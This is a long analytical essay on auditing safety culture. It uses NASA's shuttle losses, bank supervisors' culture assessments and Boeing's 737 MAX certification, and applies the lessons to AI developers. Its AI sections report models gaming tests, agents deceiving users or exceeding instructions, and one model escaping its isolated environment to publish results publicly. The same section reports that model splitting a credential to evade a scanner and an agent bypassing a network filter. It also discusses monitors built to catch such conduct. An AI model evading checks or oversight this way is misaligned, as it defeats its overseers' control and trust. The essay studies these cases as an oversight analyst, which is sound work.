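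An auditor can see the pattern without settling the dispute if she compares the date a limit changed with the date the hardware exceeded it. Interviews could mislead her, because managers would reassure her whether or not they were sincere.

### What outside reviewers told NASA

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was a standing group of outside experts that reported to NASA every year. In 1985 it warned that the shuttle was not an operational vehicle and that NASA should not treat it as one, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. This meant each flight was still partly a test, so an unexpected result called for investigation. NASA lost Challenger the following year and kept planning regular flights after the shuttle returned to service.

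In September 1999, after problems during a launch, NASA asked Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames center, to lead a team of experts from NASA, its contractors and the Defense Department. The team's report, *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), opened with a warning that NASA needed enough money and staff to stop the erosion of processes critical to flight safety. Two and a half years before Smelser's argument from 112 safe flights, the team wrote that the shuttle's past success did not rule out problems in NASA's processes and procedures, and repeated that the vehicle was experimental.

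NASA welcomed the report. Joseph Rothenberg, the head of its space flight office, said in the official response, *Statement of Mr. Joseph H. Rothenberg*, that the team had "fully endorsed" continued flights once NASA had dealt with the team's immediate recommendations. The first of these, listed in SpaceRef's *Recommendations* (2000), concern wiring. NASA was to measure how often visual inspection finds a damaged wire, which the team thought might be under 70% of the time even in ideal conditions, and to inspect hard-to-reach wiring on Columbia. Staff could complete these tasks and report them done before the next launch, but they could not do the same with the warning about overconfidence, which delayed no flight.

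*Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, describes how little NASA had changed since Challenger. The Challenger commission had asked for a safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA. NASA set up the office without that authority, and each space flight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. The board found that by the time of the Columbia accident, NASA had returned to its habits from before Challenger: too little concern about unexpected performance, a silent safety programme and pressure to meet the schedule. The board's recommendations included an independent engineering authority that would control all technical requirements and waivers. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

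After the Columbia accident, NASA again gave priority to work it had to finish before a launch. Outside reviewers wrote in a status report published by SpaceRef that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying again, and had missed chances to address the organisational faults that evaluators kept finding. On the first flight after the accident, in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off the tank but missed the shuttle. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's manager, said the mistake was that "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss", according to *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005).

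### Auditing the anomalies that a company has accepted

An auditor could have found much of this in NASA's files without being an expert on foam. She could have started by listing every anomaly that NASA had closed and noting whether staff had removed the cause, repaired the damage or only reclassified the anomaly. NASA noticed four losses from the foam ramp before Columbia. The only change to the tank that the board describes in response is a set of small vent holes, which engineers made after the 1990 loss, and the board's experiments cast doubt on the theory behind them.

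The auditor would then compare the history of each limit with the history of the defect it applied to. Engineers expected no O-ring erosion in the 1970s, but it reached 0.053 inches in 1981. The tolerance was 0.090 inches in 1984, and erosion reached 0.171 inches in 1985. A launch constraint followed, which Mulloy waived from then on. Engineers sometimes have good reason to move a limit, so the auditor has to ask what new evidence they had. Thiokol had a calculation and a laboratory test in 1984, though both depended on the ring sealing. NASA's managers had no new engineering analysis of foam loss in October 2002.

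The auditor also needs to know who could have stopped the launch and whom that person answered to. Mulloy had the power to stop it, but he was also responsible for having the boosters ready. She should check whether the same problem recurs under different names. Two NASA offices closed the 1992 foam loss under different labels, so a search for one label would have missed the other office's record.

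This method will turn up many harmless entries. Someone who objected to foam strikes in 1992 would have looked wrong for ten years. A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated a chance of about one in 1,000 per flight of losing a shuttle because its heat tiles failed, with debris responsible for 40% of that risk. An auditor can't tell from the files which accepted anomaly will kill someone, but she can rank them by the worst plausible outcome and require that people who don't answer to whoever runs the schedule reanalyze those at the top. The evidence for the method comes from two accidents at one agency, so it shows what the audit could have caught but not how many false alarms it would raise.

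### Accepted anomalies at AI developers

AI developers also find unwanted behaviour in testing, describe it and release the model. Anthropic reported in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes wrote code tailored to pass the tests without solving the underlying problem. The company released the model with partial mitigations, and in May said that its next two models took such shortcuts 65% less often on coding tasks prone to them. That is an improvement, but an auditor would also want to know what rate would have stopped the release, and whether anyone had set that limit beforehand.

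The behaviour persisted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws partly on system cards, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or went beyond their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Smelser could have said something similar about foam in 2002, but METR was reporting a finding as an outsider, not giving a reason to release anything. A system card makes an anomaly public, which NASA's internal labels did not, but it doesn't fix the anomaly. An auditor could follow each admitted problem from one card to the next and check whether the rate fell, the company stopped reporting it or the wording became milder.

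OpenAI handled one such case better than NASA usually did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internally used model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two to get past the scanner and reassembled it later.

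OpenAI paused access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on these incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. Staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the safeguards on. The monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity.

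An auditor should still examine that judgement. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI does not say whether the time-out affected the rating. If it did, OpenAI rated the outcome instead of the action, as NASA did when foam happened to hit somewhere harmless. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access, and that it is tuning the monitor to interrupt people less. Both may be fine, but to check, the auditor would replay the original incidents after every adjustment to the monitor and ask who approved each adjustment.

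OpenAI's later decisions are the best counter-example to NASA's habit of accepting known defects. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after the pause that followed the Hugging Face attack. In September it said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced this to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. Then Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its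 authorised scope in internal tests.

The shelved release is a stronger example than the August pause, which came after an attack on another company. This time OpenAI apparently acted on a test result before the public had the model, whereas neither NASA nor Thiokol called for grounding the shuttle over the O-rings before Challenger. But the shelved release also has the weakest sourcing, since it rests on a newspaper report, and it doesn't show whether staff stopped using the model inside the company. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but confidence is a poor limit because anyone can declare it. An auditor would ask who makes that declaration and whether the same person answers for the release date. If a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra ships, she should check that it passed the test its predecessor failed and that nobody had made the test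 easier.

### Anthropic's rewritten pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires" a pause when safety procedures fall behind. The change can be read as learning from experience or as relaxing a limit once it began to constrain the company.

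Anthropic describes the change as a result of what it learned over two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It added a published roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and outside review. It had also hoped that the industry would come to agree on the risks, which did not happen. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a safety argument, and it may be correct.

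The timing supports the less flattering reading. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the models are weak, and Anthropic gave it up in the same month that it admitted trouble ruling out its threshold for automated AI research, just when keeping the promise might have become difficult. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, yet an executive told TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

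The Columbia board criticized NASA's managers for blurring "accepted risk" with "not a safety-of-flight issue", though the first means there is a danger and the second means there isn't. Anthropic's argument about competitors belongs with accepted risk, because it gives a reason to continue despite a danger but no evidence that the danger is small. Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reason, unlike NASA with the O-ring waiver. An auditor should still make sure that Anthropic's board and the public don't mistake the competitive argument for a finding that the models are safe.

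Internal records could help separate the two readings. An auditor could check whether the first draft without the pause came before staff first thought that a model might trigger a pause. If it did, that would favour learning. She could also apply the previous version, 2.2, to every model Anthropic has trained since February. If the old rule would never have required a pause, dropping the rule has made no difference so far, but if it would have required one within weeks, the limit was binding. It also matters who proposed the change and whether any safety staff who objected got a written answer.

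Outsiders can already do part of this, because Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, including the three that took effect between April and May 2026. They can count how many changes tighten a requirement and how many loosen one, and check whether the loosened ones cluster around the thresholds that the newest models are approaching. A company that is learning should find that some of its old rules were too lax and others too strict. The public evidence on the timing and the stated reason suggests that a limit had begun to constrain the company. That evidence is only moderate, because a company that had honestly changed its mind about pausing on its own would probably have given the same reason.

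## How bank supervisors assess risk culture

An auditor can learn from NASA's files who relaxed a limit and when, but will find it harder to learn why people with doubts gave up, or why nobody acted when they spoke. Bank supervisors, who oversee the soundness of banks and can order changes, have tried to study such questions directly. Since 2010 some have interviewed directors, surveyed staff and sat in on board meetings to assess risk culture, the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on risk.

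### Why supervisors turned to culture after 2008

Before the financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked a bank's accounts, its control systems and its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, decided this was not enough. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) argues that the trouble in 2008 lay less in banks' governance structures than in how directors behaved within them, and that risky behaviour can be visible while profits still look healthy, which would give supervisors time to act. According to VoxEU, an economics website, DNB was the first supervisor in the world to treat culture and behaviour as risk factors.

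A supervisor's own office culture can also keep examiners from properly reporting the weaknesses they detect. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversaw several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what the institution should learn from the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Supervision* described examiners who deferred to the banks and did not follow up their concerns forcefully. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and managers sought consensus, so internal review could weaken a blunt warning before any bank saw it.

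Supervisors have also struggled to get banks to fix weaknesses. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr. Examiners had seen many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them in time.

### How the Dutch central bank examines a board

DNB usually examines an institution's culture because its regular supervisors are already worried about something there. At one mid-sized institution, staff kept breaking rules despite a fine and a stronger risk department, and the supervisors wanted to know why.

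The culture team first reads about the institution's business, committees and pay, and settles on a question, such as whether the management board or the supervisory board is really in charge. It then picks one important decision, perhaps an acquisition, and traces how the directors made it, much as an offshore inspector follows one barrier. Before it begins, the team explains all this to the board in person, because directors will say little to people they distrust.

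Each director then fills in a self-assessment of qualities such as social skills and the ability to reflect. Some have sent a CV instead, or written that they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on an answer. Interviews are the core of the method. The interviewer asks what the director was supposed to do in the chosen decision and what he actually did, and looks for contradictions. In one inspection the directors kept using the word "respect", so the interviewers asked each of them what it meant. The interviewers concluded that the directors were still getting to know one another and were too polite to criticise a colleague plainly, which the team counted as a risk.

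The team also surveys staff at all levels, and two of its members watch a board meeting. They note who speaks and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and whether directors debate a decision or approve it without discussion, and they pay little attention to the subject matter. People may behave better when a supervisor is in the room, though the chief executive of the insurer Aegon told a Dutch magazine that his meeting felt normal within minutes. DNB does not draw major conclusions from one meeting and uses it mainly to check what the interviews suggested.

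Each interviewer sorts the evidence alone before the team discusses it, and the team accepts a pattern only if evidence from several methods supports it. Colleagues who took no part in the inspection, including some from the other Dutch financial regulator, then challenge the findings, and challenge them again after the team has chosen a rating. A green rating means DNB sees no need to intervene for now. Orange means the board has to change over a longer period, and red means it has to change soon, under formal pressure if necessary. DNB gives feedback mainly in conversation, because it thinks a written report rarely changes behaviour. It then monitors what the board does.

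The method has a weakness at the red end of the scale, where supervisors place a board that cannot question its own beliefs or recognise its risky behaviour. If the directors reject the finding because it is wrong, the team may take the rejection as further evidence of a blind spot. The challenge sessions offer only some protection because the challengers are also supervisors.

By 2015 DNB had made just over 50 assessments at banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. More than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody contradicted. DNB chose many of these institutions because it was worried about them, so this share is not an estimate for the whole sector. In some cases its work led to the dismissal of board members.

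It is harder to say whether the assessments made anyone safer. A consultancy that evaluated the programme reported favourable reactions from directors at nine institutions and from outside experts, but directors have reason to avoid criticising their supervisor. DNB keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't check them. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* looks back on examinations at 19 banks since 2015, and a companion page, *From reflex to reflection*, concludes that much has improved. These are DNB's judgements of banks it had been pressing to improve. Wijnand Nuijts, who led the team, told FINSIA, an Australian professional body for finance, that the method was not a panacea.

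### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, over repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering law. It was one of several scandals at the bank, which had also mis-sold insurance and charged customers for financial advice they never received. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, appointed a panel of three to find out what was wrong with the bank's governance, accountability and culture. One member, John Laker, had chaired APRA until 2014, so the five years the panel concentrated on probably included the end of his tenure.

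The panel had about six months. Its team reviewed over 10,000 documents, interviewed more than 90 current and former directors and staff, and held focus groups with about 110 managers chosen at random. It also sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 staff and got about 6,000 replies. The panel's final report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank.

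The bank's internal auditors had already found many of the most serious problems, as BP's had at Texas City. Over three years, the average time to resolve their high-rated findings rose from 200 to 275 days. In the first half of 2016, business units closed 12% of audit findings without fully dealing with the risk. In December 2014, auditors checked five money laundering findings that the bank was meant to have fixed. Four were closed although the weakness remained. The board's audit committee followed some findings but did not track them systematically.

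The cultural evidence helps explain this. From 2014 the chief executive ran a campaign to encourage staff to speak up, and they did. The number of issues they and others logged rose by 24% in 2016. But the bank made no similar effort to fix the issues, and staff came to expect that raising a problem would not resolve it. They described a large, complicated bank in which delays were normal. Senior managers relied on one another's good intentions and challenged one another too little. When APRA told the bank in 2015 that it was not dealing effectively with significant operational risks, the bank accepted the specific examples but rejected the broader conclusion.

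The survey was less reliable than the findings log. Over 90% of respondents said their risk responsibilities were clear, and internal reviews of culture had consistently reported high awareness of risk, yet the panel found that people often did not act on that awareness. The differences between groups were more useful. About 95% of one tier of senior managers were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially, compared with 68% of middle managers, so a survey of senior staff alone would have overstated confidence.

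APRA did more to make the bank fix its problems than most of the auditors in this report did with the organizations they audited. It made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). Under an enforceable agreement, the bank had 60 days to produce a plan that named an executive responsible for each fix, as Commonwealth Bank (2018) told investors. An independent reviewer approved by APRA reported to it every three months. APRA reduced the extra capital requirement in November 2020, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had finished the plan. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank still had to show that the changes would last.

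APRA has since surveyed staff at other financial firms with a common set of questions, starting with general insurers in 2021, so that it can compare firms. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry had only its consultants' benchmarks for comparison. APRA ordered the inquiry because the bank was already in trouble, and the panel attributed the trouble largely to the bank's culture. That explanation may have the same hindsight problem as an accident investigation.

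### Does a culture score predict anything?

Statistical studies give a better idea of whether culture matters in general. In *Organisational culture and bank risk*, a Bank of England staff paper, Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021) measured culture without asking staff about it. They put 20 indicators on a scale from 0 to 1 and took a simple average for each of 150 banks and building societies. The indicators included internal fraud, customer complaints, whistleblowing reports, the age and gender mix of senior staff, and whether a bank sent accurate data to its regulator on time.

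They compared this culture score with each bank's z-score two years later. The z-score measures distance from insolvency as the number of standard deviations by which a bank's return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its capital. If a bank earns 1% on its assets, has capital worth 9% of them, and its return has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, its z-score is (1 + 9) / 0.5, or 20. The researchers' summary, *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness* (2021), reports that a culture score one standard deviation better goes with 25% less risk, and that banks with culture scores two standard deviations below average had a 50% higher risk of failure.

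This is a substantial link, but part of it may come from how the score was built. Two of the indicators were how a bank weights its assets for risk and whether supervisors had made it hold extra capital. Supervisors demand extra capital from banks they already consider risky, so the score partly includes the risk it is supposed to predict. The main result also uses a calculated distance from insolvency, and a count of actual bank failures would be more convincing.

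The researchers say that two further tests, an instrumental-variable estimate and a comparison of matched banks, support a causal link from culture to risk. The first works like the use of wind measurements in the Gulf of Mexico study. It requires a factor that affects risk only by changing culture, and such a factor is hard to find because most things that shape a bank's culture also shape its business. The evidence for a correlation is good, but the evidence that culture affects risk is only suggestive.

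Other studies have found similar correlations. *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila, 2023) examined individual loans and found that banks with aggressively competitive cultures approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and lost more money, while banks that emphasised control and safety did the opposite. But a bank may hire aggressive people because it has chosen a risky strategy, in which case changing the culture alone would do little to reduce risk.

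### Does supervision lower risk?

Better causal evidence exists on supervision in general, though it does not isolate the examination of culture. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happened after the regulator of American savings and loan institutions moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in 1983 and most of the supervisory staff did not go. Institutions in that district then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The loss of supervision is a plausible cause, because the regulator did not move the office in response to the institutions' risk-taking. But Texas also had an oil slump in the 1980s, so the researchers had to separate the two effects.

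*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. A bank that ranks among the largest in its district gets more attention from supervisors than an equally large bank in a district with many bigger ones. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, and did not grow more slowly or earn less. This comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the office move because banks' locations aren't random, but it covers more recent and more ordinary supervision.

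Who examines a bank also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn, on a schedule fixed by law. Federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule decided who came, the examiners probably caused this difference. Banks also failed more often where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, though this is only a correlation. The paper attributes the leniency mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

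### Objections to judging culture

The ratings in that study concerned matters such as capital and loan quality, for which examiners have manuals and numbers. Examiners will probably disagree even more about culture. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, some supervisors accept that culture has no agreed definition, and some worry that judging a firm's values turns supervision into moral judgement. DNB replies that perceptions are legitimate evidence because people act on them, and that using several methods and repeatedly challenging the findings reduces bias. A harder test would be to have two teams examine the same board separately and compare their ratings before discussing it.

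Suss and colleagues think surveys mislead because staff can learn the right answers and because long-serving employees stop noticing what is odd about their workplace. Their own indicators are harder to prepare for, but they accept that a bank that knows which indicators are used may improve those and neglect everything else. They suggest changing the measures over time.

A shortage of expertise also limits these assessments. Few bank supervisors trained in psychology, and Nuijts had 13 experts for about 100 assessments over eight years. Some people, including some of DNB's own staff, complained that it was doing the work of management consultants. DNB answered that its mandate was financial stability, which a board's behaviour can threaten. That justifies looking at behaviour, but a regulator that can cause directors to lose their jobs needs better evidence than a consultant who only advises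 them. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, told Starling Insights that he is careful not to focus too much on culture, because governance affects behaviour and supervisors shouldn't be too philosophical.

American regulators have since moved the other way. In 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations, and that November it published principles directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to devote excessive attention to processes and documentation. Examiners can still issue findings about culture, but the principles make it harder to do so before the culture has cost the bank money, which is when DNB wants to act. One argument for the change is that Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors fled, and an examiner can measure those dangers without studying the bank's culture.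 But examiners also left many findings open there, which better measurement would not have fixed.

### What an assessor could observe at an AI developer

An assessor at an AI developer could follow one decision, as DNB does. She might choose a release that a safety specialist opposed, read the messages and minutes, interview people on both sides and compare their accounts. OpenAI's 2025 release of the flattering version of GPT-4o would have been a good choice, because some expert testers had felt something was off. She would ask how their unease reached the decision-maker, and whether testers have spoken up more or less often since.

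One decision may be unusual, so she would also need records covering a longer period.

| Question | What she collects | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Who wins when a launch date meets a safety objection? | Every written objection in the past year, with the planned and actual release dates | Staff may stop objecting once they expect to lose |
| How does the company record dissent? | The objector's own notes, the minutes, and the summary that the board received | The real argument may have happened in a corridor |
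| What happens to people who object? | Their pay, promotions, transfers and departures over 18 months, next to those of similar colleagues | Few people object, and people leave for many reasons |
| How fast does bad news travel? | The time from the first message about an incident to the first director who heard of it | Some messages are missing or deleted |

Departures will often be too few to be conclusive. Suppose eight people objected to releases last year, and 15% of comparable staff leave in a typical year. Chance alone would produce three or more departures among the eight about one time in ten, and four or more about one time in 50. With three departures, the auditor would have to interview the people who left and read their managers' messages.

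The auditor should speak to junior staff as well as leaders, given the gap between the two at Commonwealth Bank. If the company allows it, she could also watch a meeting that decides on a release. She could build a small version of the Bank of England score from by-products of normal work, such as corrections to published safety reports, missed deadlines for promised tests and turnover in the safety team. She would need to change the list now and then and not announce it.

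### What the public can see

Outsiders have only a little of this evidence. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a joint letter. Many staff therefore seem willing to sign a collective statement, but that is easier than telling a manager alone that next week's release should wait. The total would be more informative if it were broken down by company, with each company's headcount and a record of what happened to the signatories afterwards.

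Staff have also resigned over safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism is more credible than an anonymous complaint because he gave up a senior job to make it. It is still one person's account of an internal dispute, and the people who stayed may have seen it differently.

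Silence after a departure is also hard to interpret. In the same month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred leavers from criticising the company and put their vested shares at risk if they did. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the terms. Since 2024, Anthropic's safety framework has included a promise not to use such clauses in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns, and an anonymous way for staff to report breaches of the framework. An auditor could check the promise by reading a sample of exit agreements, and could check the reporting channel by counting the reports and tracing what happened to each. If there are no reports, she should find out whether staff know the channel exists.

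### Too few companies to compare

Banks have thousands of peers, so a supervisor can say that a bank has three times the usual number of open findings, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. In a sample of 150 banks, a correlation of about 0.16 between culture and risk is statistically significant at the 5% level, while in a sample of five companies it would have to be about 0.88. Even a real effect among AI developers as strong as any in the banking studies would probably not be detected.

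Comparing teams inside one company is more promising. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, an Australian research project, surveyed 113 business units at three large banks. In 95% of the units, staff agreed about their risk culture, and scores varied within each bank. A developer might have 30 teams that train, test, secure or sell its models. An assessor could check whether the teams with worse scores also take longer to fix findings or report fewer incidents than their logs contain, and repeat the comparison every few months to look for changes.

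The result would still be a correlation, and a comparison between teams can't reveal a weakness that they all share. If the chief executive punishes bad news, every team may learn to hide it, and the scores will look much the same across the company. To find that kind of weakness, she would have to examine the company's leaders, as DNB does.

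## Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX and AI self-assessment

Pressure from managers does the most harm when the people under pressure also certify that a product is safe. American aircraft makers employ people in this position, and those at Boeing approved much of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI developers also judge whether their own products are dangerous, usually without oversight from a regulator.

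### Why the regulator delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets American safety standards for aircraft and issues certificates to show they are met. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the standards, a production certificate confirms that the factory can keep building to that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets approved companies do some of this work on its behalf. Boeing's engineers supply the data, and a separate unit of Boeing employees decides whether the data show compliance. The employees in this unit legally represent the FAA, which chooses what to delegate and audits their work.

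The FAA delegates certification work to Boeing mainly because Boeing has more engineering expertise. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends the arrangement, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The agency could not repeat the company's analysis, and delegating routine work leaves its specialists free to focus on new or risky features.

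Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. American regulators have used private delegates in some form since the 1920s, and between February 2009 and the grounding of the MAX in March 2019, US airlines carried several billion passengers and lost one in an accident. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA should keep delegating. The record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but it also reflects the work of pilots, air traffic control and maintenance crews, and the use of older designs whose faults had come to light over decades. No comparable country flies as much without delegates, so the effect of delegation itself is hard to isolate.

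### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Flight tests in 2016 showed a similar problem at low speed, so Boeing made the software more powerful.

| | First design | As sold from 2017 |
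|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | A steep angle between wing and airflow, together with a high g-force | The steep angle alone |
| Where it worked | Fast, tight turns | Low speed as well |
| Largest movement of the tail at one time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Sensors that measured the angle | One | One |

The tail could move just under five degrees in that direction, so two activations came close to the limit. The software could also activate again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it.

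Boeing's hazard assessment did not keep up with changes to MCAS. Certification guidance ranks a failure by its worst likely effect and sets a maximum rate for each rank. Boeing ranked a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which permits about one per 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" ranking would have permitted about one per billion hours and ruled out relying on one sensor, because no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 350 aircraft flying eight hours a day logs about a million hours a year. Across that fleet, the "major" limit would allow about ten false activations a year, compared with one in a thousand years under the "catastrophic" limit.

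The ranking assumed that pilots would recognise a misfire and correct it within about four seconds. The September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Several of Boeing's delegates knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design continued to rely on one.

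### What the FAA was and was not told

The committee also obtained the record of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, but it knew only about the first design. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training group, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

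After the crashes, the FAA asked aviation authorities from several countries to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight control system. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function and that Boeing did not update them when the design changed. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) described this as a failure to brief regulators adequately.

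The FAA shared the blame. Some of its flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become stronger, but the specialists who assessed the hazard did not. The reviewers criticised the agency for assigning "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" to the new design (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019). The FAA also delegated more as the project went on, and by November 2016 Boeing's delegates were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The reviewers thought that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a special analysis, because Boeing was using the tail in a way it had not before. They were judging with hindsight, but their view is plausible, since such an analysis is meant for unusual uses of existing parts.

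The design was also not corrected quickly enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The agency's later review, FAA (2022), lists the software's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the strength of the tail movement as separate safety issues. The repaired software compares two sensors and acts once per event, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

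### Pressure on the people who sign

In a November 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) notes that the international reviewers also found signs of such pressure. The survey does not show how often delegates approved something they thought unsafe. But the FAA relied on signatures from a group in which many felt pressured, and it did not have the survey.

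The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. On the MAX, the specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, and managers accepted Boeing's argument against it. So a regulator can have the skills to check a company's work and still not use them.

### What the reform law changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each delegate individually. Companies face penalties if they interfere with delegates or conceal safety-critical information, including details of software that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical new feature until it has checked the assumptions behind it. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations and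 bars the FAA from rewarding its staff for meeting manufacturers' schedules.

Pressure on delegates continued after the law passed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for events between September 2023 and February 2024. One reason for the fines was that an employee had pushed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the delegate had found that it did not meet the standards.

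In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that contractors could repair some rivets, but nobody recorded the opening, so nothing prompted an inspection afterwards. This was a failure of change review rather than delegation, because the FAA itself had been issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019. Its own staff had passed this aircraft without finding the problem, which was hidden behind a cabin wall.

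The FAA then spent six weeks auditing the factory floor. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, with 97 alleged breaches, and that Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, failed seven of 13. The audits covered a production line that the FAA had supervised for years, though they were not a random sample of Boeing's work. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and too focused on paperwork audits. The Baker Panel had made much the same criticism of BP's audits in 2007.

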